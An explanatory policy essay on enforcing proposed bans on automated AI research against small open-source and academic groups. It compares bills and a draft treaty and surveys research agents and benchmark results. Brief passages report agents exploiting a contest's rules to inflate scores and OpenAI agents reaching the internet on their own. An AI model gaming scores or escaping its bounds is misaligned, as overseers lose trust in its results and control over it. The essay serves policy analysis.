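# Enforcing a ban on automated AI research against open-source and academic researchers

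## Automated AI research and the argument that a ban cannot reach small groups

Automated AI research is work in which AI systems propose, code, run and judge experiments meant to improve AI systems, with little human work on each step. Several bills and treaty drafts would prohibit or restrict it because it could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task. The companies that train the most advanced models do so in enormous data centres, which any government can find. But universities, start-ups and hobbyists can download capable models for free, connect them to public research software and run experiments on a handful of chips. Sceptics conclude that a ban would bind the big companies and hardly anyone else.

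### Models, chips and computing power

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. A program shows the model text or tasks, measures its errors and adjusts the weights, repeating this many millions of times. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Training takes far more hardware than inference. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Once trained, the same model runs on a cluster of only a few GPUs.

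Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor what customers do and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and from then on anyone can download, run and modify them. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Researchers measure the computing used in a training run or an experiment in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Because chips differ in speed, researchers often express hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would compute equally fast. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision common in training. A university group running 32 of them for 30 days at 40% of top speed would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP. A company running 50,000 of them for 90 days at the same efficiency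 would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶, some 4,700 times as much. Lawmakers who want to treat the two differently can set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a rule applies.

### What the machines do, and how much of it

A language model on its own can only give answers. A research agent combines the model with software that lets it edit code, run experiments and read the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this software the harness and describes the agent as observing and acting in a loop until it reaches a stopping condition. For example, an agent asked to make a small model learn faster might read the training script, change one setting, train for twenty minutes, keep the change if the error has fallen, and then try something else. It can repeat this all night unattended.

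This idea is narrower than some others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, including a programmer asking a chatbot to fix a bug. Automated AI research is also broader than recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The overnight agent, for example, may find one useful setting and stop there. Chen and colleagues draw a similar line between bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside test, and an open-ended kind, where the system also rewrites the test. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern the bounded kind, with people still auditing the outcomes.

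The practice is already routine inside the large companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The Reuters account in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and ran fully autonomously in none of it. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share Claude led had been under 1% in February. It also explains that at the fourth level of the scale used, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at the fifth no person intervenes. The 26% is Anthropic's own estimate, based on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records and rated by Claude models.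 It is still the published figure that comes closest to measuring automated AI research in the sense used here.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a cruder measure, the hours that agents run. By mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

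It is harder to establish how much all this speeds up progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the question at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

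### Why some people want it prohibited

Toner and colleagues report two main worries. One is that people will understand and control less of the research as AI takes over more of it. The other is that faster progress would give researchers, officials and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. In the worst case, each generation of systems builds a better one faster than the last, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also worries that a company whose internal models pull far ahead of anything the public can use might gain great economic power, or a marked advantage in cyber operations or in persuading people.

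Some AI developers share part of the concern. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but writes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders has used such statements to argue for legislation. When he announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, he pointed to company leaders' acknowledgement that they are losing control of the technology (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

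Barnett justifies banning automated AI research, and not just superintelligence, on the grounds that a system able to speed up AI development may produce a catastrophically dangerous successor even if it is harmless itself. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can verify that every copy is gone, so a government that waits for one to appear will act too late. Such a rule is called a precursor-activity ban because it forbids an activity that could lead to superintelligence, rather than superintelligence itself. Many people share Barnett's concern but reject a ban. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, a much weaker measure than prohibiting it. IFP, which examined their letter, favours setting thresholds for the riskiest activities and steering resources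 elsewhere once a company crosses them.

### Who would have to obey

A large developer here means one that trains frontier models in data centres with thousands of AI chips or more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. Their buildings, electricity contracts and chip orders leave records.

Small actors have at most some tens of data-centre AI chips, but their circumstances vary widely. A start-up usually rents its chips from a cloud provider. It has a registered office, investors and a bank account, so it has a lot to lose. A university group shares a departmental cluster, answers to funders and administrators, and publishes its findings, so it is hardly secret. An online collective consists of volunteers, often in several countries, who meet on chat servers, share code and pool whatever hardware they can borrow. It may have no legal entity that a regulator could contact. An individual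 may own one or two chips or rent a few by the hour, and may work under a pseudonym. Firms with several hundred chips fall between large and small, and the drafters of a ban have to decide how to classify them.

### Four things "reach" can mean

Disputes about whether a ban could reach small groups often confuse four claims. Coverage means that the ban legally applies to these groups. Detection means that the authorities can find out what they are doing. Deterrence means that the ban discourages them from doing the banned research. Prevention means that they could not do it even if they tried, because the model will not run, the chips block the job, or they lack the necessary materials.

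In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligence. If a legislature copied those words into a ban on automated AI research, the ban would cover a doctoral student who leaves a research agent running overnight on the department's eight-chip server to try out variations on a training method. The offence would go undetected if nobody outside the department looked at the server's logs, and nothing would prevent it, because the server runs whatever code it receives. The ban might still deter the student, even though no official could have caught the offence. The student might stop because a conviction would end their career, or because the university's lawyers had written to every laboratory, but might also carry on.

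### The sceptical argument

With the terms in place, the case against such a ban comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Small actors already have capable models and agents. Open-weight models are free to download, and so is software that turns them into research agents.
2. Useful AI research fits on a few chips. A better training method or a better way of choosing data can show its worth on a small model, long before anyone pays for a large one.
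3. The authorities cannot find such use of chips. An eight-chip server draws about as much power as a few kitchen ovens, and from outside the building an experiment on it looks like any other computing.
4. Nobody can recall released models and software. Copies sit on private disks in many countries, and their owners need no further contact with whoever published them.
5. Law and the threat of punishment will not stop those who remain. Many researchers will obey, but the ones who carry on will be those who are anonymous, live abroad or believe strongly in the work.

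Therefore the ban binds only large developers.

Sceptics can fully accept that a ban could apply to small groups on paper, since a legislature can make a prohibition as wide as it likes. They argue that enforcers could not detect the research because small clusters are invisible, prevent it because the model weights have already been released, or deter the holdouts because they do not care. Sceptics also claim that agents are capable and experiments are cheap, in order to show that the people who escape the ban matter. They need to show this because every criminal law misses some offenders, and nobody calls a law useless for that reason alone. If serious research took thousands of chips, failing to find a server with eight would make little difference.

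Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, warns that a model capable of automating AI research could rapidly improve methods through inference alone, on hardware far too small to attract notice. Rules aimed at human researchers would then lose much of their force. He sees this as a reason to act before anyone trains such a model, though a sceptic who thinks open-weight models are already good enough to automate the research will see it as a reason not to act at all.

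The main reply is that failing to reach small groups need not defeat a ban, because discovering a method is not enough to build a dangerous system. If building one takes a training run on tens of thousands of chips, only large developers can do it, and a rule that binds them blocks it wherever the method came from. A student who discovers a training method twice as efficient as today's could publish it and train a small model, but would lack the chips to go further. Enforcement is easier because, as Barnett notes, the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The plan he discusses relies on this concentration. It prohibits training above a compute threshold and moves every sizeable cluster into a monitored site.

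But his plan also restricts research, because algorithmic progress brings dangerous systems within range of smaller clusters each year by reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability. Distributed training, in which separate groups of chips linked by ordinary networks train one model together, could let many small clusters stand in for a large one. Some improvements need no training run, such as a better harness, which can immediately make an existing open-weight model more capable on the chips its owner already has.

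## What the proposed bans forbid and whom they cover

Whether a ban covers a small group depends on its wording, and the current proposals differ a great deal. Some forbid AI systems that have certain capabilities. Others forbid or ration AI self-improvement, and a draft treaty would also stop governments from funding, teaching or publishing the research. Several apply to any person, while others name a handful of companies. No legislature has passed any of them, but California and New York have passed milder laws whose coverage depends on revenue and computing power.

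### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. Its permanent ban on superintelligence has attracted the most attention. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition covers an agent that tunes small models overnight.

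The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the department. A university group with 32 H100s would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so small actors could still train their own models from scratch during the pause.

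A threshold of 10²⁵ operations may still cover developers who modify someone else's model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so this run took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵. A start-up that fine-tunes the model, meaning that it continues the training briefly on its own data, adds very little computing, but the resulting system has still been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A court would have to decide whether the threshold counts only the start-up's computing or everything that went into the model.

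The bill's separate provision on precursors matters most for automated AI research. Del Schlangen, who criticises the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of the six, and internal use counts as deployment. Stan describes the traits more mildly, as warning signs to watch for, but Casar presented the provision to reporters as a ban.

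Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for organisations, including those that attempt to get round the rules. They compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen points out that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, so a defendant could be convicted without intending to build anything forbidden.

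The sponsors' summary lists no exemption for universities or open-source projects. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the pause's 10²⁵ threshold supports that. But the precursor definition, as Schlangen quotes it, depends on what a system can do, with no reference to computing power or revenue.

Strictly speaking, this provision prohibits systems capable of automated AI research, regardless of how they are used. Someone who had such a system and used it only to sort photographs would still violate the provision, so a prosecutor would not need to prove that any automated AI research had taken place. Running AI experiments with an agent that lacks this capability would not be a violation.

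What the bill covers then depends almost entirely on the meaning of "automate". If it means doing all of AI research without people, no current system qualifies, since even at Anthropic, AI did none of the work fully autonomously. If it means doing large parts of the research under supervision, Claude already qualifies. The sponsors seem to favour the second reading, since they said in the press release announcing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes from this that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier companies build now. On that reading, it would also outlaw any open-weight model that can do the same work, along with every downloaded copy.

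The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in this form (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and it lapses when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Its definitions may well remain relevant after that, though, because Casar wants to use them again.

### Bills against recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" to do this would be a priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that the Act uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so Casar's answer leaves open what the skinny bill would forbid. If the skinny bill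 used the Act's precursor language about automating research, it would cover the same people as the Act. If it instead defined recursive self-improvement as AI systems building their own successors, it probably wouldn't cover an agent that tunes an unrelated small model.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes from a summary he gave to CNBC. The bill would forbid recursively self-improving models, as well as any model that rewrites its own central goals, or the controls that contain it and shut it down, without human involvement. The ban would last until the federal government has safeguards in place and an agency has given its approval. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would people who knowingly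 deploy an unauthorised system. "Knowingly" is a higher bar than recklessness, and it would protect a hobbyist who did not know that a system needed authorisation.

Khanna clearly has large developers in mind. The new agency would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab. But the published summary leaves open whether the ban would apply only to those four companies or to everyone, since a law can direct an agency to focus on a few firms while its ban applies more widely.

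California's bill explicitly covers only large developers. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would cap the share of computing power that the largest labs may devote to recursive self-improvement. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it targets the five fastest-moving labs. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent verifiers would check the labs' monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package from the same day as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium would stop the activity rather than limit it.

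A cap on the share of computing used for automated AI research makes sense only for an organisation that does many things with its chips. A student who uses an eight-chip server only to run a research agent devotes 100% of it to such research, and halving that share would hardly make anyone safer. Even at a large lab, somebody has to decide which computing counts. The run that trains the next model improves the company's AI, but agents may have had only a small part in designing it.

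### Precursors in Britain and in a draft treaty

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit superintelligence but "monitor and restrict" its precursors, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose it on 8 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the bill targets AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to displace or circumvent human authorities, and that new criminal offences would support the ban. Under the rules for precursors, a doctoral student might have to register an experiment or accept limits on it, whereas the American bill would forbid the agent altogether. The burden on small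 groups depends on which activities count as precursors and what the restrictions require. The bill is a private member's bill without government backing, so it has little chance of becoming law.

The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, goes furthest. *Article VIII*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would classify five kinds of work as Restricted Research. One is any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. Another is distributed training and "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". The other three are research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and the design of better ones.

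The article covers research by people as well as by machines. A mathematician who found a more efficient training method with pencil and paper would be doing Restricted Research. The article sets no minimum number of chips, although the treaty separately limits how many chips anyone may run without monitoring. The clause on consumer hardware targets methods that would help small actors, and a large developer would have little use for most of them.

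A division of the treaty's international agency would then classify Restricted Research as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled work and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prohibit and prevent Banned work by "any entity" on their territory. They also could not assist, encourage or share Banned work, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

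This last rule binds governments, which makes it narrower than it first appears. A ministry could not fund a banned project, and a state university probably could not teach the method. It is less clear how the rule applies when a private volunteer posts code on a private company's website. The government has not published anything, but it may have "assisted" by allowing the page to stay up. Alternatively, posting the code might itself count as Banned Research, which the government must prevent. Each country would have to settle this in its own legislation.

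### Laws that apply only above a certain size

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which is where automated AI research takes place. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

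New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds. It requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 measured size by spending on computing instead of revenue. It also excluded accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, so a research exemption is not especially hard to write.

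Small actors fall far below these numbers. The group with 32 chips would need about 250 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weight model is also outside SB 53, which covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. But these laws require disclosure and planning, and they do not limit how much research even the largest developers can automate. They therefore show how a legislature can exempt small groups, but provide little evidence of how a ban would work.

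Congress has considered similar thresholds. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, also lists "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as separate defined terms. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. It applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket, and sets fines of at least $1 million per day of violation, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The bill treats an open-source release as deployment, so it would affect small groups indirectly, by regulating the company that publishes the weights they download.

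### Four test cases

The table shows how the main texts differ when applied to a student, a volunteer, a start-up and a university group, and the reasons follow it. The California column also applies to New York.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Khanna's bill | MIRI's Article VIII | California cap and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student whose agent tunes a small model overnight | Yes, if the agent can "automate" research | Probably not | Depends on what the agent finds | No |
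| Volunteer who maintains research-agent software | Unclear | Probably not | Possibly | No |
| Start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model to write training code | Probably | Unclear | Probably | No |
| University group that studies automated research for safety | Yes, if its agents work well | Only if a model improves itself | Probably | No |

Eight H100s running for ten hours at 40% of top speed perform about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the American bill's threshold for advanced AI. Using so little compute does not exempt the student, because the precursor ban applies to the agent, whatever the size of the model it tunes. Khanna's bill would not cover the student's work, because an agent that adjusts another model has not improved itself. It would apply if the student let the agent fine-tune its own weights and then continue with the new version.

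Under Article VIII, the legal status of the student's overnight experiment may depend on its result. A setting that helps only one small model does not improve how anyone builds frontier models, but if it also works on large models, it is Restricted Research. The student cannot know which is true before running the experiment.

The volunteer writes only the harness, which can do nothing without a model and may not count as a "system". But the volunteer will test each new release by connecting it to an open-weight model, which creates a complete research agent on their own computer. If the agent is good enough, merely possessing it violates the American bill. It is less clear whether publishing the harness does. The bill forbids external deployment, but a court might not regard a harness without a model as a deployed system. Under Article VIII, the harness could count as an improvement in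 the efficiency of AI development, particularly if large developers adopted it to build frontier models.

The start-up faces more legal risk because it is deliberately making a model better at AI research. That looks like developing a system with the first precursor characteristic, and the firm would probably describe its work to investors in similar words. The investors could be liable too, since the bill also forbids funding. Under Khanna's bill, much depends on what the training code is for. A model that writes code for customers' image classifiers is a programming tool, but one that writes the code for training its own next version may be improving itself, even if an employee starts the training run.

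The university group might fare worst under the American bill, strange as that would be. If it wants to study whether agents cheat on experiments when nobody is checking, it needs agents capable of doing the research, and the ban on possessing them, as Schlangen quotes it, applies regardless of purpose. The group would also find it harder than a hobbyist to deny recklessness. A hobbyist may not know how capable an agent is, but the group measures this and publishes the results, so its own paper would be the best evidence against it.

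Under Khanna's approach, an agency could approve such a group's activity. Under MIRI's treaty, the research division could classify safety studies as Controlled and let them proceed under monitoring. However, Article VIII does not guarantee this, and findings about how agents fail often also show how to make them work.

### Whether anyone can draw a clear line

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as automated AI research. Toner and colleagues would include even a chatbot fixing a bug, while Anthropic's scale separates supervised work (level four) from work in which nobody intervenes (level five). A legislature could define "automate" at either level, and its choice would determine whether a ban covers work that is already routine or work that does not yet exist.

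"Greatly accelerate" is no easier to judge. Schlangen says people could argue over whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic would count. METR's range runs from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which few people would call a great acceleration, to 2.9 times, which most would. METR had the company's cooperation and weeks to work on the question. A doctoral student would have to make the same judgement alone about a model downloaded that morning, and could go to prison for being reckless.

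Read literally, a ban on automated AI research would also cover some older software. Machine-learning groups have long used programs that try hundreds of learning rates (the size of each adjustment in training) and keep the best. Such a program proposes experiments, runs them and judges the results without human help, though it contains no language model and poses no known danger. Prosecutors would presumably ignore it, but researchers may not want to rely on that, and criminal wording this loose is also open to constitutional challenge.

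The drafters have reasons for writing broad definitions. Barnett argues that governments must act before a dangerous system exists, because they cannot recall one afterwards. By the same reasoning, a definition that covers a system only once it is dangerous applies too late. Narrow definitions are also easy to evade. The federal assault-weapons ban of 1994 named particular guns and listed features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, and manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles with too few of those features to be banned. An AI law that named today's methods would probably be evaded in the same way within months. To address this, MIRI's draft lets its research division revise the categories and answer researchers' questions about the boundaries. This seems better than leaving a criminal trial to settle those questions first, though it gives the officials who run the division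 a great deal of power.

The sponsors of the American bill argue mainly from the companies' conduct. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to halt or delay development if their systems outran their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. It also cites an incident where more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. Casar adds that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own risk tolerance. These are good reasons not to let large developers decide when a capability has become dangerous, but they do little to justify applying the rule to everyone in the country. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for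 confronting the danger, asked for "a more measured approach".

A legislature could define a narrower offence by forbidding anyone to run a language-model agent on experiments meant to improve general-purpose AI models unless a person approves each experiment. This would exempt the learning-rate program and the owner of an idle model, but would still cover the student if the small model were a general-purpose one. The narrower rule would be easier to evade, since a student can approve two hundred experiments in a minute without reading them. Violations would also be harder to prove, because investigators who seize the server would have to establish what its software did overnight, whereas under the American bill they need only show what it can do.

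## What small groups can do with open models and research agents

The sceptics' first premise, that small actors already have capable models and agents, is partly right. With free software and one data-centre chip, a small group can start an agent on experiments the same day. Agents do well when a program can score every attempt, but they have so far done badly when they had to invent a method and judge its worth themselves.

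### How a research agent works

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released a well-known public example in March 2026. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) gives an agent a small language model to improve and lets it experiment overnight. Only three files matter. The first prepares the training text and contains the scoring code, and nobody edits it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third gives the agent its instructions in plain English, and the human edits only this one. The agent then works through a loop:

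1. It reads the instructions and the training script and proposes a change, such as a deeper network or a different learning rate.
2. It edits the script to make the change.
3. It trains a new model for exactly five minutes.
4. The scoring code tests the new model on text that was not in its training data. The score is the number of bits it would take to encode each byte of that text using the model's predictions, so a lower score means better predictions.
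5. If the score has fallen, the agent keeps the change. If not, it goes back to the old script.
6. It proposes another change, starting from whichever script survived.

Five-minute runs allow about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The time limit also makes comparisons fair, since a larger network may learn more from each passage but gets through fewer of them in five minutes. The drawback, as Karpathy notes, is that the loop finds the best model for the owner's chip, so nobody can properly compare results from different machines.

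The program needs a single Nvidia GPU, and volunteers have adapted it for smaller computers such as MacBooks. Renting an H100 for eight hours at $3 an hour would cost $24, plus the cost of the language model that acts as the agent. The instructions suggest Claude or Codex, which rely on closed models, but users can substitute any model that can edit files and run commands.

Most of the experiments yield no change worth keeping. According to ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models, Karpathy's agent ran 83 experiments in its first session and kept 15 of the changes. A two-day run of about 700 experiments produced roughly 20 changes worth keeping. Together they reduced training time by 11% for a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A graduate student could have made the same changes by hand, but could hardly have run 700 experiments in two days.

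### Frameworks that do more

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, covers more of the research process. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper. Sakana estimated that the first version, released in 2024, cost under $15 a paper. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed to beforehand.

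Passing peer review is only limited evidence of a paper's quality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that because papers cost so little to generate, a developer can submit many and announce only those that are accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. In two experiments, NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

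Prime Agent, from the American company Prime Intellect, coordinates many agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports more than 300,000 downloads of Prime Agent since its launch in August. To demonstrate the system, Prime Intellect had it rewrite its own code in the programming language Rust. Over two weeks, it directed more than 2,000 agents, all running on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China. The task was software engineering rather than AI research. The project ran on Prime Intellect's own servers, so few small groups could repeat it at that size. But it shows that an open-weight model can keep a very large team of agents working on one job.

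### Tasks with a score

The best public evidence on tuning comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy using as few resources as possible. In one version, contestants try to reduce the number of training steps. They may change the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and a few other settings.

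In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the speedrun for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs and cut the number of steps to 2,930, against 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. The runs took about 14,000 hours on H200s, Nvidia chips similar to the H100 but with more memory. That equals 42 chips running non-stop for the two weeks, around the most that a small actor would have.

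A later experiment, described in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, used less hardware and also included open-weight models. Each of its 153 runs, spread across 18 models, used eight H200s for up to eight days. At $4 per chip-hour, renting the chips for the longest run would cost about $6,000, which many university groups could afford. The table gives some of the best results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The last column shows how far each model got from the starting recipe towards the human record.

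| Model | Weights | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 35.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (run unfinished) | Open | 12.3% |

The published step counts imply that the starting recipe took about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600, and that no model matched the record. But Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly matched Opus 5 and clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol. It closed 52.2% of the gap with the Prime Agent harness and 45.8% with Moonshot's own coding harness.

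Open-weight models have also sped up the code that runs on AI chips. In January 2026, researchers used a method called TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to rewrite a program used in AlphaFold, the protein-folding system. The new program was over 15% faster than the best version written by human engineers, and they put the cost of the method at a few hundred dollars per problem.

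In these examples a program checks the result, and the agent can try again at once if it fails. Chen and colleagues likewise find that, across the research they surveyed, systems improve most where a formal check, such as a proof checker, decides what counts as better, and least where the only guide is a model's own evaluation. Even a numerical score needs some supervision. Fable 5 cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, but people first had to separate its real gains from tricks that exploited the rules.

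### Agents that improve their own harness

An agent can work on its own harness in the same way. AIDE², from the company Weco, has an inner loop that runs experiments and an outer loop that edits the inner loop's tools and instructions, keeping the edits that raise its scores on separate benchmarks. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on a Chinese technology site, reports that AIDE² found seven improvements in eight days of unattended work. Another system, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming in real software projects, from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the model's weights.

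Such gains matter for a ban only if they carry over to other work, and a harness can overfit to the test used to develop it. Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to repair their harness after some disappointing pilot runs. The model gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the harness, but none of the changes seemed to address the underlying problems. Verification also accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement in one study that 虎嗅网 cites.

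Models have also begun to edit their own weights, with smaller effects. The same overview describes a 27-billion-parameter model that did this for eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. One H100 can hold a 27-billion-parameter model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The speedrun results suggest a similar lag in tuning. Kimi K3, whose technical report came out in July 2026, reached 2,930 steps, matching the record Opus 4.7 had set in May. This may overstate Kimi K3's ability, since the May results were public and could have helped later entrants. No open-weight model in the test came close to Fable 5.

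An average also hides large differences between tasks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with closed models on programming tests. On DeepSWE 1.1, Kimi K3 scored 68.5%, between Fable 5.1 (67.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (74.1%). On Terminal-Bench 4, where agents carry out difficult jobs by typing commands, it scored 21.5%, against 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Long research projects probably resemble the second test more than the first. Cognition, which sells coding agents, then trained Kimi K3 further and raised its Terminal-Bench 4 score to 27.3%, about half the closed models' scores.

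*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot experiment, gives some idea of how much an older model slows its user. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. A group with only the older model would work at roughly half speed on such a job, but would still finish it.

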